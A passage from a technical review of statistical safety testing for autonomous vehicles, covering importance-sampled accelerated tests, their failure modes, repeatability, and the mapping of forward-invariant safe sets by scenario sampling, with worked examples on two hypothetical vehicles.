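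The test produces 2,261 collisions, but its estimate is only about as precise as one from 100 collisions under plain sampling, because 44 of the collisions supply two thirds of the estimate. The variance is lowest when each kind's share of the test is proportional to its share of traffic times the square root of its collision probability. For A, a test with those shares would run more hard braking, with 93% hard braking and 7% cut-ins, and would reduce the total to about 51,000 runs. But the tester would have to know A's collision probabilities before measuring them. This test would also leave out ordinary following entirely, which avoids biasing the estimate only because A never collides there.

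### Early accelerated tests

In principle, the best q samples only collisions, in proportion to how often each occurs in traffic. Every run would then end in a collision with a weight of exactly P(D), so a single run would be enough to find P(D). Constructing this q requires already knowing P(D), so practical methods use an approximation of q.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, did this for a simulated vehicle following another car. They modelled the lead car from 163,332 recorded episodes of car following. In their model, the lead car's next acceleration depends on its current acceleration and speed, plus a random term. An optimiser found the most likely sequence of random terms that would cause a crash, and the test drew its random terms around that sequence. They varied the planned time of the crash at random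 so that the test covered both early and late crashes.

They ran both kinds of test until the half-width of an 80% confidence interval was 20% of the rate.

| Event | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 times |
| Moderate or worse injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 times |
| Gap below 30 feet | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 times |

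The accelerated test needed 3,000 to 4,000 runs for each event, so the differences in speed-up mostly reflect how rare the events were. Plain sampling needs about 41 crashes to reach this precision, which implies the vehicle crashed roughly once in ten million runs.

These conditions were unusually favourable because the tested vehicle was a simple cruise controller and the optimiser used its equations, so this was not black-box testing. When Zhao and colleagues used a less carefully chosen q, drawing each of the lead car's accelerations from a uniform range, the estimate had not settled after a million runs, because the car's braking and accelerating mostly cancelled out and left it easy to follow.

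A related study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), replaced hand-tuning of q with the cross-entropy method, an automated search that repeatedly moves q towards the scenarios that caused crashes in the previous round.

### Tests in heavier traffic

With more vehicles, the weights can vary enormously, because the weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for each choice by each vehicle at each time step. Feng and colleagues use a known lower bound on the variance of one run. Relative to the squared collision rate, that variance is at least e^K − 1, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the ideal distribution. K grows in proportion to the number of choices. If each choice adds 0.1 to K, a 10% relative standard error requires at least 172 runs for a scenario with ten choices and at least 2.2 million for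 one with 100 choices.

The test changes only the few choices most likely to matter. Every second, for each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies how often human drivers make that manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash with the tested vehicle. It then adds up the results for each vehicle. With probability ε, the vehicle with the highest total drives as people normally do; otherwise it favours the dangerous manoeuvres. All the other vehicles drive normally, so their choices do not affect the weight.

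Feng and colleagues used standard driver models as stand-ins for the tested vehicle, so that they could estimate the chance of a crash without knowing how it worked internally. They tested two driving programs in 400-metre runs on a simulated highway. The test changed fewer than 2% of the nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

| Tested vehicle | Miles per crash in ordinary traffic | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
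|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Second | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

The estimated crash rates agreed with those from plain sampling, overall and for each of five crash types in the second vehicle, within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but only within the simulation. All the traffic data came from daytime driving on dry highways, and the test did not cover perception errors.

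### The curse of rarity

The next step was to train a neural network to control the dangerous vehicles. Rarity also makes this training difficult, because critical events are such a small share of the many possible traffic situations that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. It gets worse as vehicles improve, because a safer vehicle has fewer critical events to learn from.

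Neural networks learn by applying corrections averaged over many examples. If only one example in a million contains a critical event, nearly all of the others add noise. Liu and Feng prove that using only the critical examples would reduce the variance of the average correction at least a million-fold under simplifying assumptions, mainly that the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average.

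Dense reinforcement learning, published in 2023, applies this idea. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, and the dense version discards moments when nothing dangerous is happening. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the researchers drove real autonomous vehicles among virtual traffic on two test tracks. The article gives the reduction in test miles as 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000.

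If a reduction by a factor of 10,000 applied to deaths, RAND's 8.8 billion miles would shrink to 880,000. One car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour on a test track would still need four years to cover that distance, and a software update could make the result out of date.

### Dangerous tests without weights

The second vehicle in the 2021 study crashed in 4.6% of its accelerated runs. In ordinary traffic it crashed about once in six million runs of the same length, so the raw crash rate was nearly 300,000 times too high. The weights correct this because the test records how likely each dangerous manoeuvre was under both P and q.

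A purely adversarial test searches for whatever will make the vehicle crash. Because it always picks the worst manoeuvre, it does not draw scenarios from a known distribution. Zhao and colleagues criticise worst-case testing for ignoring how probable its scenarios are, which leaves the real-world risk unknown.

Weighting also cannot correct a test that includes only some of the dangerous scenarios. If a tester runs only close cut-ins and weights them correctly, the result is 0.50 collisions per 100,000 encounters for A and 2.00 for B. These figures count only collisions from cut-ins, so they are minimum values for the overall rates, and A's is only a third of its true rate. Weng and colleagues note that importance sampling must therefore also include some ordinary, obviously safe runs.

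### Failures that the test rarely draws

The vehicle described earlier with practically the same collision rate as A collides only in ordinary following, in 1.5 of every 100,000 such encounters. The equal test of 133,000 runs includes about 44,300 of ordinary following, so there is a 51% chance that none of them ends in a collision. The estimated collision rate and its calculated standard error would then both be zero.

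If one run ends in a collision, the estimate comes entirely from that run's weight of 2.97 and is 2.23 per 100,000. For this vehicle, the equal test would need about 20 million runs to reach a 10% relative standard error, three times as many as plain sampling.

A tester can detect dominant weights by squaring the sum of the collision weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. This gives the effective number of collisions, which is about 100 for A and one for a test that depends on a single crash. The tester can't use it to detect a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. The mixture used by Feng and colleagues offers some protection, because it keeps the weight of each changed choice at or below 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, the limit is two for one changed choice but rises to 1,024 for ten in a row.

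### Wrong traffic and wrong physics

An error in P(x) is harder to notice. Suppose cut-ins are twice as common as the tester believes, so their share is 0.0002 and the share of ordinary following is slightly lower. A's real rate is then 0.0099 × 0.001 + 0.0002 × 0.05, or 1.99 per 100,000, about a third higher than before. But the equal test would give the same results, because a third of the runs would still be cut-ins, A would still collide in 5% of them, and the tester would still use the old weight of 0.0003.

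The estimate would stay at 1.49 with a standard error of 0.15, more than three standard errors below the real rate. More runs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. Only new traffic data or crashes on the road would reveal the error. Once the tester knows the correct share, doubling the weight of the cut-in collisions raises the estimate to 1.99 without new runs.

Chance errors in the recorded shares also limit the precision. A cut-in share based on ten recorded cut-ins has a relative standard error of 32%. That alone gives B's estimate an error of about 29%, because most of B's collisions come from cut-ins. Zhou and colleagues cite this dependence on traffic data as a main reason to avoid crash rates altogether.

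Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to make the simulated traffic more realistic. Lu and colleagues compared their generator of dangerous traffic with a standard traffic predictor, in 1,000 runs each, starting from recorded highway situations. The standard predictor kept only the six most likely patterns of behaviour, so it underrepresented rare but dangerous ones. If the traffic model gives a scenario a probability of zero, importance sampling also gives it a weight of zero, whatever q is.

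When Liu and colleagues tune the errors of simulated drivers to match real crash statistics, they assume that crashes caused by an error rise in proportion to its probability. This holds only for small changes. For example, if a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, doubling the probability of inattention quadruples the number of such crashes. They therefore adjust the probabilities in repeated small steps. Matching human crash statistics is a useful check, but the simulation could still contain too many or too few situations that humans handle well and an autonomous vehicle does not.

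*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. It models how a crash develops, starting with the drivers' intentions, then their awareness of the risk, their emergency response, and finally the collision. This could make the simulated crashes more realistic, but to estimate a collision rate from them, a tester would still need the probability of each scenario in real traffic and in the test.

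The simulated vehicle must also behave like the real one. If the simulator's brakes were too weak and A collided in 10% of cut-ins instead of 5%, the estimate would be 1.99, the same as if cut-ins were twice as common, so a tester could not tell from the estimate which error had occurred. Driving a real car among virtual traffic, as in the 2023 study, avoids errors in modelling the car's brakes and tyres, but a model still determines how the other road users behave.

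### Repeating the same test

Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated the 2021 method 100 times on one vehicle and got 100 different estimates. The number of runs per repetition also varied widely, up to nearly 90,000. For two other driving programs, which were generally worse, the maximum was about 4,000.

Estimates will differ because any random sample varies, but they should not differ by more than the stated error allows. When they do, one likely cause is the stopping rule. Testers often keep running simulations until the calculated error is small enough, but they calculate that error only from the collisions seen so far.

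This can fail for Vehicle A. Suppose the tester draws the three kinds of encounter equally often and stops when the half-width of a 90% confidence interval is 30% of the estimate, the standard in the 2021 study. Reaching that precision actually takes about 40,000 runs. But after about 1,800 runs, the tester will have seen about 30 cut-in collisions, and there is a 55% chance that no hard-braking collision has occurred. In that case, the cut-in collisions alone would satisfy the rule, and the test would stop with an estimate of about 0.5 per 100,000, a third of A's true rate.

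Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents this early stop, but the number needed depends on the vehicle. With equal draws, vehicle A needs 133,000 runs for a 10% relative standard error and vehicle B needs 13,300. A testing programme that uses the same number of runs for both must therefore run 133,000 for each to reach that precision.

Capito and colleagues calculate the number of runs beforehand from P, q and an upper limit on the risk of the vehicles to be tested. They divide the possible results into intervals and report the midpoint of the interval containing the estimate. All testers use the same randomly placed intervals, so testers whose estimates differ slightly usually report the same result.

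They tried this on three controllers for balancing a pendulum, testing each one 100 times with 145,800 runs per test. All 100 results for each controller were identical. They also tested two controllers for a simulated walking robot. Under the ordinary stopping rule, the riskier controller ranked as safer in 35 of the 1,225 possible pairs of tests.

Making the estimates repeatable also makes them less precise. In the pendulum tests, the intervals were about 0.14 wide, so A's rate of 0.0000149 and B's rate of 0.0000220 would almost certainly fall in the same interval. Narrower intervals need more runs. The simplest version of the method, which ignores P and q, would need more than ten trillion runs to estimate A's rate to within 10%. The main version uses P and q to reduce the number of runs, but its published tests allowed for failure risks of up to 30% or 35%, far above any plausible collision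 rate per encounter.

### No best order for every possible vehicle

All of these methods assume that the tester has some idea which scenarios are dangerous. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) proves that without any such knowledge, no way of ordering or sampling a given set of scenarios is better than another. On average over all possible black boxes, every method has the same chance of producing a given sequence of results in a given number of runs. The proof, which adapts the "no free lunch" theorem from optimisation, does not cover tests that allow the other road users different actions.

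For example, suppose there are only three scenarios, and a vehicle either collides or does not collide in each. That makes eight possible vehicles. If all eight are equally likely, half of them collide in the first scenario tested, whichever one it is. Half of those also collide in the second. The results so far give no information about the remaining scenarios, so the tester has no basis for choosing the next one.

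The theorem is correct, but its assumption is very unrealistic. Under it, a car that crashes only on an empty straight road is as likely as one that crashes only when somebody cuts in. In the formal version, any situation can follow any other, so a car could be 100 metres behind another one moment and touching it the next. Plain sampling would also fail under this assumption, because in the small case above, a vehicle that passed the first two scenarios would still have a 50% chance of a collision in the third.

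Weng and colleagues acknowledge that systems tested in practice are never complete black boxes, and that successful accelerated tests therefore do not contradict the theorem. They argue that the theorem becomes more relevant as vehicles become more complex, because scenarios that are dangerous for one vehicle may not be dangerous for another. Different scenarios are dangerous for A and B, for example.

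The 2021 study suggests that some knowledge carries over. Its first vehicle was built on the same driver models that served as stand-ins, while its second learned to drive by reinforcement learning, yet the test saved more runs on the second. But both vehicles drove on the same simple highway, where a small gap and a high closing speed are dangerous for any car.

The theorem shows that the savings depend on A's collisions being concentrated in the rare encounters that the test draws more often. If A had the same collision probability in all three kinds of encounter, drawing them equally often would nearly triple the variance instead of cutting it 50-fold. A test built around small gaps should therefore work well for most cars, but it may take longer than plain sampling to detect a car that brakes for shadows on an empty road.

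## Mapping the states in which the vehicle stays safe

Weng and colleagues at Ohio State University map a vehicle's safe set, the collision-free states that the vehicle does not leave once inside. The tester still runs sampled scenarios and treats the vehicle as a black box, but gets a region of states with an error probability instead of a crash frequency.

### Car following in three numbers

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The state at any moment consists of the gap between the cars, the follower's speed and the leader's speed. A run is then a path through a three-dimensional space, with one point per time step.

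Suppose vehicle B from the earlier example is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when another car cuts in ahead at 15 m/s. B brakes at a steady 6 m/s² until it stops, and the other car can brake at up to 8 m/s². B needs 20²/12 = 33.33 metres to stop. The other car, braking as hard as it can, needs 15²/16 = 14.06 metres. B is therefore certain to avoid a collision only if the gap is at least 33.33 − 14.06 = 19.3 metres. For other speeds, the gap B needs is

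v₀²/12 − v₁²/16

where v₀ is B's speed and v₁ is the other car's.

With a starting gap of 15 metres, the gap never falls below about 13 metres if the other car keeps its speed, and B collides only if the other car brakes harder than about 6.1 m/s². This starting state therefore lies outside the safe region on the map, even though it adds very little to a collision rate if drivers rarely brake that hard.

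### The failure set and the safe set

The map starts from a failure set, which contains every state the tester considers unacceptable. In car following, these are the states where the gap is zero or less.

A set of states is forward invariant if a trajectory that starts inside it never leaves. It is robustly forward invariant if this holds whatever the disturbances, within stated limits. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, count as a disturbance anything that affects the motion but is missing from the state, such as tyre friction, the slope of the road or the software's stored route points. They write the motion as

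s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t))

where s is the state, ω is the disturbance, and f combines the tested vehicle with the traffic around it. The tester can observe what f does but doesn't know its formula.

A safe set is a robustly forward invariant set that contains no failure states. The definition must exclude failure states because collisions and the states that inevitably lead to them also form a forward invariant set.

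The states in which B has at least the gap it needs form a safe set. The margin is the actual gap minus the needed gap. While both cars brake, the gap shrinks at the rate v₀ − v₁, the difference between their speeds. B's stopping distance shrinks at the rate v₀. The other car's shortest possible stopping distance shrinks at the rate v₁ if it brakes fully, and more slowly otherwise. If the other car brakes fully, these changes cancel and the margin stays the same. If it brakes more gently, the margin grows. A state with a margin of zero or more can therefore lead only to other such states.

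This argument covers all future time, although it requires checking only one time step. If every state in a set leads to another state in the set after one step, a vehicle that starts in the set stays in it after any number of steps. A ten-second run without a collision is weaker evidence, because it may end with the vehicle one second away from a crash.

A vehicle can have several safe sets, and the union of any two is also a safe set. Weng and colleagues look for the largest one.

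### Building an almost safe set

For a real vehicle, nobody has a formula like B's, and no finite number of runs can check every state in a continuous space. Weng and colleagues therefore aim for an almost safe set. To test whether a candidate set qualifies, the tester does the following:

1. Cover the set with cells of half-width δ. With speeds up to 24 m/s, gaps up to 60 metres and δ = 1, each cell spans 2 metres and 2 m/s for each car, and the whole space has 4,320 cells. δ can differ between gap and speed, since they have different units.
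2. Draw starting states at random from the centres of the cells in the candidate set.
3. Run a scenario from each starting state and check whether it collides or leaves the set.
4. Accept the set if the results show, with confidence 1 − β, that the probability of leaving is at most ε.

Real vehicles and traffic vary from run to run, even from the same starting state, so a single success from a cell proves little. The method therefore uses random sampling and an exit probability. If behavior from a given state never varied, one run from each cell would be enough at this resolution.

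ε is not a collision rate. It counts exits from the set, most of which need not end in a crash, and it gives every cell the same weight if the tester draws them equally often, however common those situations are in traffic. It is also an average over the set. In a set of 4,000 cells, an ε of 0.001 allows four cells from which every run leaves, or 4,000 cells from which one run in a thousand does.

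### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs comes from the same formula as for a test without collisions, with the exit probability ε in place of the collision probability:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, N is −2.3026 / −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,302 runs.

| Exit probability ε | Runs at 90% confidence (β = 0.1) | Runs at 99% confidence (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 459 |
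| 0.001 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Every run must stay inside the set, and none may collide. One 2021 version of the theorem, by Weng and colleagues, includes only the collision condition, but their 2022 paper on adversarial tests includes both. The first condition is essential because a run that leaves the set without colliding has reached a state that the test has not shown to be safe, so the step-by-step argument for lasting safety no longer applies.

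The formula does not include the size of the set or the number of dimensions, so a larger set does not require more runs. The runs are spread more thinly over a larger set, though. With 4,000 cells and 2,302 runs, each cell has a 56% chance of never being a starting point. The test puts an upper bound on the total share of bad cells but does not check every cell.

### Finding the set

A tester rarely knows in advance which set to test. If the candidate includes B's close cut-ins, an early run will probably end in a collision, which shows only that the set as a whole is not safe. Weng and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that changes the set as it goes:

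1. Start with every collision-free state in the chosen range, covered by large cells.
2. Draw a cell at random and run a scenario from its centre.
3. If the run ends in a collision, remove the starting cell and the cells that earlier runs have linked to it, and record them as unsafe.
4. If the run reaches a collision-free state outside the set, add a cell around that state, unless it is among those recorded as unsafe. Record a link between the new cell and the starting cell.
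5. After any change to the set, restart the count of successful runs at zero.
6. When N runs in a row have changed nothing, accept the set for the current ε, δ and β. Then reduce all three and continue with smaller cells.

In practice the tester stops once ε, δ and β are small enough. If the process continued forever, the probability of finding the largest safe set would approach one, provided the starting cells were small enough to fit inside every separate part of that set.

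Simpler algorithms, such as one that only removes cells, can fail even with unlimited runs. Suppose a cell covers gaps from 18 to 20 metres at the speeds in B's example. A run from its centre, at 19 metres, can end in a collision because B needs 19.3 metres. The removal-only algorithm then permanently discards the whole cell, including the safe part above 19.3 metres. The full algorithm can add that part back later, when the cells are smaller.

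Another simple algorithm starts from one state and adds every state the vehicle reaches from there. If the vehicle has two separate safe sets, the algorithm will find only the one it started in. Legged robots can have safe states that are separated in this way. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that withstood at least 100 pushes when stepping in place and when walking at 0.4 m/s, but fell in two of five trials at 0.2 m/s, so a single speed limit would not describe where it is safe.

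Restarting the count weakens the stated confidence. The theorem gives 90% confidence for a set that the tester chose before the runs, but the algorithm may test hundreds of candidate sets, and each unsafe one could pass 2,302 runs by chance. Testing the final set once more with 2,302 fresh runs would avoid this problem, as long as the tester doesn't repeat that test until it succeeds.

### Checking only the edge of the set

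The tester can save many runs by starting only near the boundary. If the state can change by no more than a fixed amount in one time step, any trajectory that leaves the set must first pass through a layer along the boundary that is at least as thick as the largest possible step. The tester therefore only needs to check that no trajectory leaves the set from this layer.

With time steps of 0.1 seconds and speeds up to 24 m/s, the gap changes by at most 2.4 metres per step, and each of the two speeds changes by less than 1 m/s. The layer therefore covers only a few metres of gap in a space that extends to 60 metres. States near the boundary are not necessarily near a collision. At 20 m/s behind a car doing 15 m/s, for example, B's boundary is at a gap of 19.3 metres.

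A cut-in breaks the assumption of small steps if the state includes only the car directly ahead. When another car moves into the lane, the gap can drop from 40 metres to 15 in one time step. This can put B outside the safe set, even though it was well inside a moment earlier. A map of car following therefore covers a cut-in only from the moment the other car is in the lane. To cover what happens before that, the state must include vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, which adds dimensions. With ten cells per dimension, three dimensions need 1,000 cells and 13 need ten trillion.

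The tester can also limit the other road users' actions to those that push the state closest to the boundary. In car following, this means full braking by the leading car. Weng and colleagues needed five times as many samples in one example when they drew the leading car's accelerations uniformly instead.

### When different testing policies give the same map

The testing policy affects the map because it determines how the other road users behave. However, two policies can produce very different collision rates and still lead to the same map.

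An action is feasible under a policy if the policy can choose it in the current state, however rarely. It is critical if it could take the vehicle out of the candidate set. Weng and colleagues prove that two policies lead to the same safe set if they share the same critical feasible actions in every state that the algorithm samples and if ε, β and δ all go to zero.

The next table applies this to B's cut-in at 20 and 15 m/s. Under the ordinary and dangerous policies, the other car sometimes brakes at 8 m/s², and otherwise at no more than 6 m/s². Under the gentle policy, it never brakes harder than 6 m/s².

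| Testing policy | Hardest braking | Share of runs with that braking | B's collision rate from a gap of 15 metres | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 m/s² | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 19.3 m |
| Dangerous | 8 m/s² | 1 in 2 | 50% | 19.3 m |
| Gentle | 6 m/s² | All | 0% | 14.6 m |

Changing from the ordinary to the dangerous policy raises the collision rate from 0.1% to 50% but leaves the smallest safe gap at 19.3 metres, because full braking is possible under both policies. Importance sampling could convert the 50% back to 0.1%, but only if the tester knew how often real drivers brake that hard. The safe gap doesn't depend on that frequency. The gentle policy doesn't meet the first condition, and its map differs in that a cut-in at 15 metres counts as safe.

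The second condition matters because every real test stops at some ε above zero. At ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a tester using the ordinary policy could easily accept a map that includes the 15-metre start. Even if all 2,302 runs began there, there would be a 10% chance that the other car never braked fully in any of them, and in practice only a few runs would begin there. Lowering ε to 0.00001 makes the tester more likely to find the problem but requires about 230,000 successful runs. With the dangerous policy, one or two runs from that start would probably reveal the problem.

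Testing rare actions under an ordinary policy therefore still takes many runs. With the map, though, the tester can make these actions common without weighting the results afterwards. Weng and colleagues note that a more dangerous policy also reaches the final set in fewer runs, provided it meets the first condition.

To map the safe states, the tester must still decide which actions are possible, including how hard people can brake, whereas a collision rate requires an estimate of how often they brake hard. If the other car could brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, B would need 20.8 metres. In an example with the tested vehicle between two others, Weng and colleagues did not let the car behind accelerate. If they had, the two other drivers could have cooperated to cause a crash from any starting state, and the safe set would have been empty.

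Maps can also rank testing policies. Weng and colleagues call one policy more aggressive than another if its safe set lies entirely inside the other's and is smaller. By this definition, the dangerous policy in the table is more aggressive than the gentle one, but only as aggressive as the ordinary one. If each of two policies makes the vehicle unsafe in some states where the other does not, neither is more aggressive. The definition avoids a problem with ranking policies by collision rate, which is that a vehicle can do well against the policy with the higher rate and still fail against the other.

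### Maps from recorded driving

Nobody can choose the starting states on public roads, so Weng and colleagues developed a version that uses recorded driving to map the states the vehicle has already visited.

The tester first converts the recordings into states. Three numbers describe each state in car following. For traffic on all sides, Weng and colleagues use 13 numbers, which are the vehicle's own speed and the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each of six surrounding regions. Adding the positions of two pedestrians brings the total to 17. The tester then removes every state that was part of a run ending in a failure, along with the states linked to it.

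Cells work badly for the remaining points. Where data are sparse, cells large enough to join the points also cover a lot of space that the vehicle never visited. The result also depends on where the tester places the cells. Weng and colleagues instead wrap the points in an α-shape. In three dimensions, this is the shape left after a ball of radius α removes all the space it can reach without containing a point. A very large ball leaves the convex hull, the shape of a sheet stretched tightly around the points, while a very small one leaves only the points. Weng and colleagues search for an α that gives a close fit while keeping all the points in one connected shape.

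They report three numbers for the shape.

- **Exit probability.** If N recorded transitions in a row start and end inside the shape, then ε is at most 1 − exp(ln β / N). This is the earlier formula solved for ε. With 10,000 transitions and β = 0.001, ε is at most 0.00069. A fleet's recordings have no single natural order, so Weng and colleagues average ε over all possible orders.
- **Density.** This is the number of observed safe states divided by the volume of the shape. A low density means that most of the shape is space between observations.
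- **Occupancy.** This is the volume of the shape divided by the volume of the whole range under study.

For example, 50,000 observed states in a shape with a volume of 10,000 have a density of 5. The range in B's example has a volume of 60 × 24 × 24 = 34,560, so the occupancy would be 29%.

These figures can distinguish the two trips to Times Square that had the same upper bound on the failure rate. The vehicle records many states with other road users nearby at 6 p.m. but almost none on empty streets at 3 a.m., so its 3 a.m. map of these encounters is small. When the occupancy is small, a small exit probability is weak evidence of general safety, because the vehicle may have stayed in easy conditions.

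The exit probability is less informative than it appears because the tester builds the shape around the observed safe states and then checks whether those same states are inside it. If the recordings contain no failures, every transition passes, and ε depends almost entirely on the number of transitions. Building the shape from half of the recordings and counting exits in the other half would be a fairer test.

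The formula also assumes that the transitions are independent draws from ordinary traffic. Transitions recorded a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them may contain far less information than 10,000 separate encounters. It further assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is not true of software that uses earlier observations. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail, and warn that their results from public datasets may not represent the vehicles' actual safety.

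### Later sampling methods

Before sampling was used to check invariance for vehicles, *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) used observed trajectories to verify, with a stated probability, that a system stays inside a set. A 2025 survey, *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describes sampling as a simple and scalable way to estimate invariant sets. To reduce the number of samples needed, it suggests active learning, in which earlier results guide the choice of new samples.

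Some recent work deals with the problem of fitting a set to the same samples that test it. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) is about a related task, finding states from which some choice of control can keep a system safe. In the notation used here, its condition is

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + m + 1)

where m is the number of coefficients the method adjusts to shape the set. With ε = 0.001, β = 0.1 and 20 coefficients, N is about 47,000, compared with 2,302 for a set fixed in advance. The two guarantees are not identical, but the difference gives an idea of how much it can cost to find a set and validate it with the same data.

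A single ε also cannot distinguish a few states that always fail from many states that fail occasionally. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) considers two ways of sampling a system with random disturbances, using either one disturbance per state or many. Repeating the test from the same state helps to separate the two kinds of failure but requires more runs. The guarantees cover one step at a time. They are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the result may be slightly wrong and has a small chance of being very wrong.

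### Reachability analysis inside the vehicle

Engineers who have a model of the vehicle can calculate a safe set instead of sampling it. Backward reachability analysis starts from the collisions and works out which earlier states could lead to them. The remaining states are safe. Forward reachability analysis starts from the current state and works out everything that could happen next, so it shows only whether the vehicle is safe at that moment. Both methods depend on the accuracy of the model. Weng and colleagues argue that this makes them unsuitable for independent certification, because a designer with an accurate enough model could use it to build a provably safe robot, while a proof based on a less accurate model would not show that the robot is safe.

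Developers have nevertheless used reachability analysis to make driving decisions safer. *SanDRA* (2025) checks decisions proposed by a language model against the states that other road users could reach. It also keeps a fail-safe plan that ends in an "invariably safe state", such as following the car ahead under a cruise controller proved correct. Such a state is safe indefinitely, the property that a forward invariant set provides.

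*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same step-by-step reasoning to vehicles whose view is partly blocked. The vehicle carries out an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, wherever the other road users could be by then. Otherwise it follows the fallback it found one step earlier. If it starts in a safe state and the calculations cover everywhere others could be, it always has a safe option. But the calculations only cover road users who obey certain traffic rules, so the guarantee may not hold when someone breaks them.

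These calculations must finish before the vehicle has to act. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) reports that they are too slow for complex traffic, and that conservative assumptions often overestimate the risk and lead to overly cautious driving. It proposes using a neural network to approximate them faster. Such approximations must also be checked. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) does this by drawing random states from a learned safe set and bounding the probability of a violation, again with an ε and a β.

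Safe sets have had less influence on how outsiders test finished vehicles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) found that most statistical work on vehicle safety still concerned miles driven, while the statistics of scenario tests remained largely unexplored. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) returned to averages such as the collision rate and looked for ways to make different testers get the same result. Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a third-party programme that also relies on a crash rate, which they consider necessary to show that autonomous vehicles benefit society overall.

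## Testing safe sets against collision rates

Weng and colleagues argue that safe sets describe a vehicle's safety better than a collision rate does. Their experiments show that a safe set can locate failures that are hidden in a single average rate, but not that it measures rare collisions more precisely or with less testing. Collisions were common in most of the simulated tests, and several of the reported advantages come from the choice of units or the amount of data.

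### Two robots in a simulator

The most favourable result for safe sets comes from a 2021 simulation by Weng and colleagues of two small robots moving on a flat surface. Each state consists of six numbers, two for the robots' relative position and four for their velocities. The robots collide when their centres come within 1 metre of each other.

The tested robot heads for a random target. A control barrier function limits its movements by rejecting any acceleration that would take it out of a region calculated to be safe. The other robot either behaves the same way or chases the tested robot by predicting its path.

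With the chasing policy and an exit probability ε of 0.001, the mapping algorithm needed 5,250 runs on average, and the resulting set left out 1.078% of the collision-free states. Plain sampling gave a collision rate of 1.089% after 50,000 runs. Weng and colleagues conclude that the set gives nearly the same result with about a tenth of the runs.

The close agreement is partly luck. At that rate, 50,000 runs produce about 545 collisions, so the plain estimate has a relative standard error of 4% and a 95% interval of 1.00% to 1.18%. This is too imprecise to confirm the size of the set to within a relative error of 1%.

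The grid was also coarse. Its smallest cells were 1 metre wide, but an even ring of unsafe states around the zone of contact would be about half a metre wide. Errors at different velocities may have partly cancelled out.

The tenfold saving is uncertain too, because plain sampling used more runs than a rough estimate needs. With 5,250 runs, it would have found about 57 collisions, with a relative error of about 13%. A fair comparison would use the same number of runs for both methods and measure how much their estimates vary between repetitions. Capito and colleagues later required standard risk tests to be repeatable in this way and reliable across different manufacturers' products.

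Most versions of the set method also needed fewer runs than importance sampling, even without counting the data used to prepare the importance sampling. But importance sampling can help only a little when the collision rate is as high as 1%. In the car-following study by Zhao and colleagues, it reduced the number of runs needed far more for crashes than for short gaps, which were much more common. The robots' collision rate is about 730 times vehicle A's rate of 1.49 per 100,000, so the experiment provides little evidence about events as rare as A's collisions.

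### When set size gives the collision rate

Weng and colleagues calculate the failure rate as the share of the collision-free state space that lies outside the largest safe set. This works only if the tester draws starting states uniformly by volume and every run that starts outside the set ends in a collision.

Vehicle B shows how much the weighting matters. For gaps up to 60 metres and speeds up to 24 m/s, B has less than the gap it needs in 15% of the range, so the formula would give a failure rate of 15%, or about 15,000 per 100,000. B's collision rate in traffic is 2.20 per 100,000 encounters, roughly 7,000 times lower, because drivers seldom put B in those states and, when they do, seldom brake as hard as they can.

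Drawing starting states uniformly does not guarantee that the collision rate will match the share of the range outside the safe set. Suppose the other car brakes at 8 m/s² in one run in 1,000 and at 6 m/s² in the rest. B would then collide in about 13% of uniformly drawn runs, though 15% of the range is outside its safe set. The difference comes from states marked unsafe on the map where B collides only if the other car brakes at 8 m/s².

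To turn a map into a collision rate for the road, a tester must know how often each state occurs in traffic and how often it leads to a collision. This requires the same traffic data as any other estimate of the rate.

### Five ways of driving the car ahead

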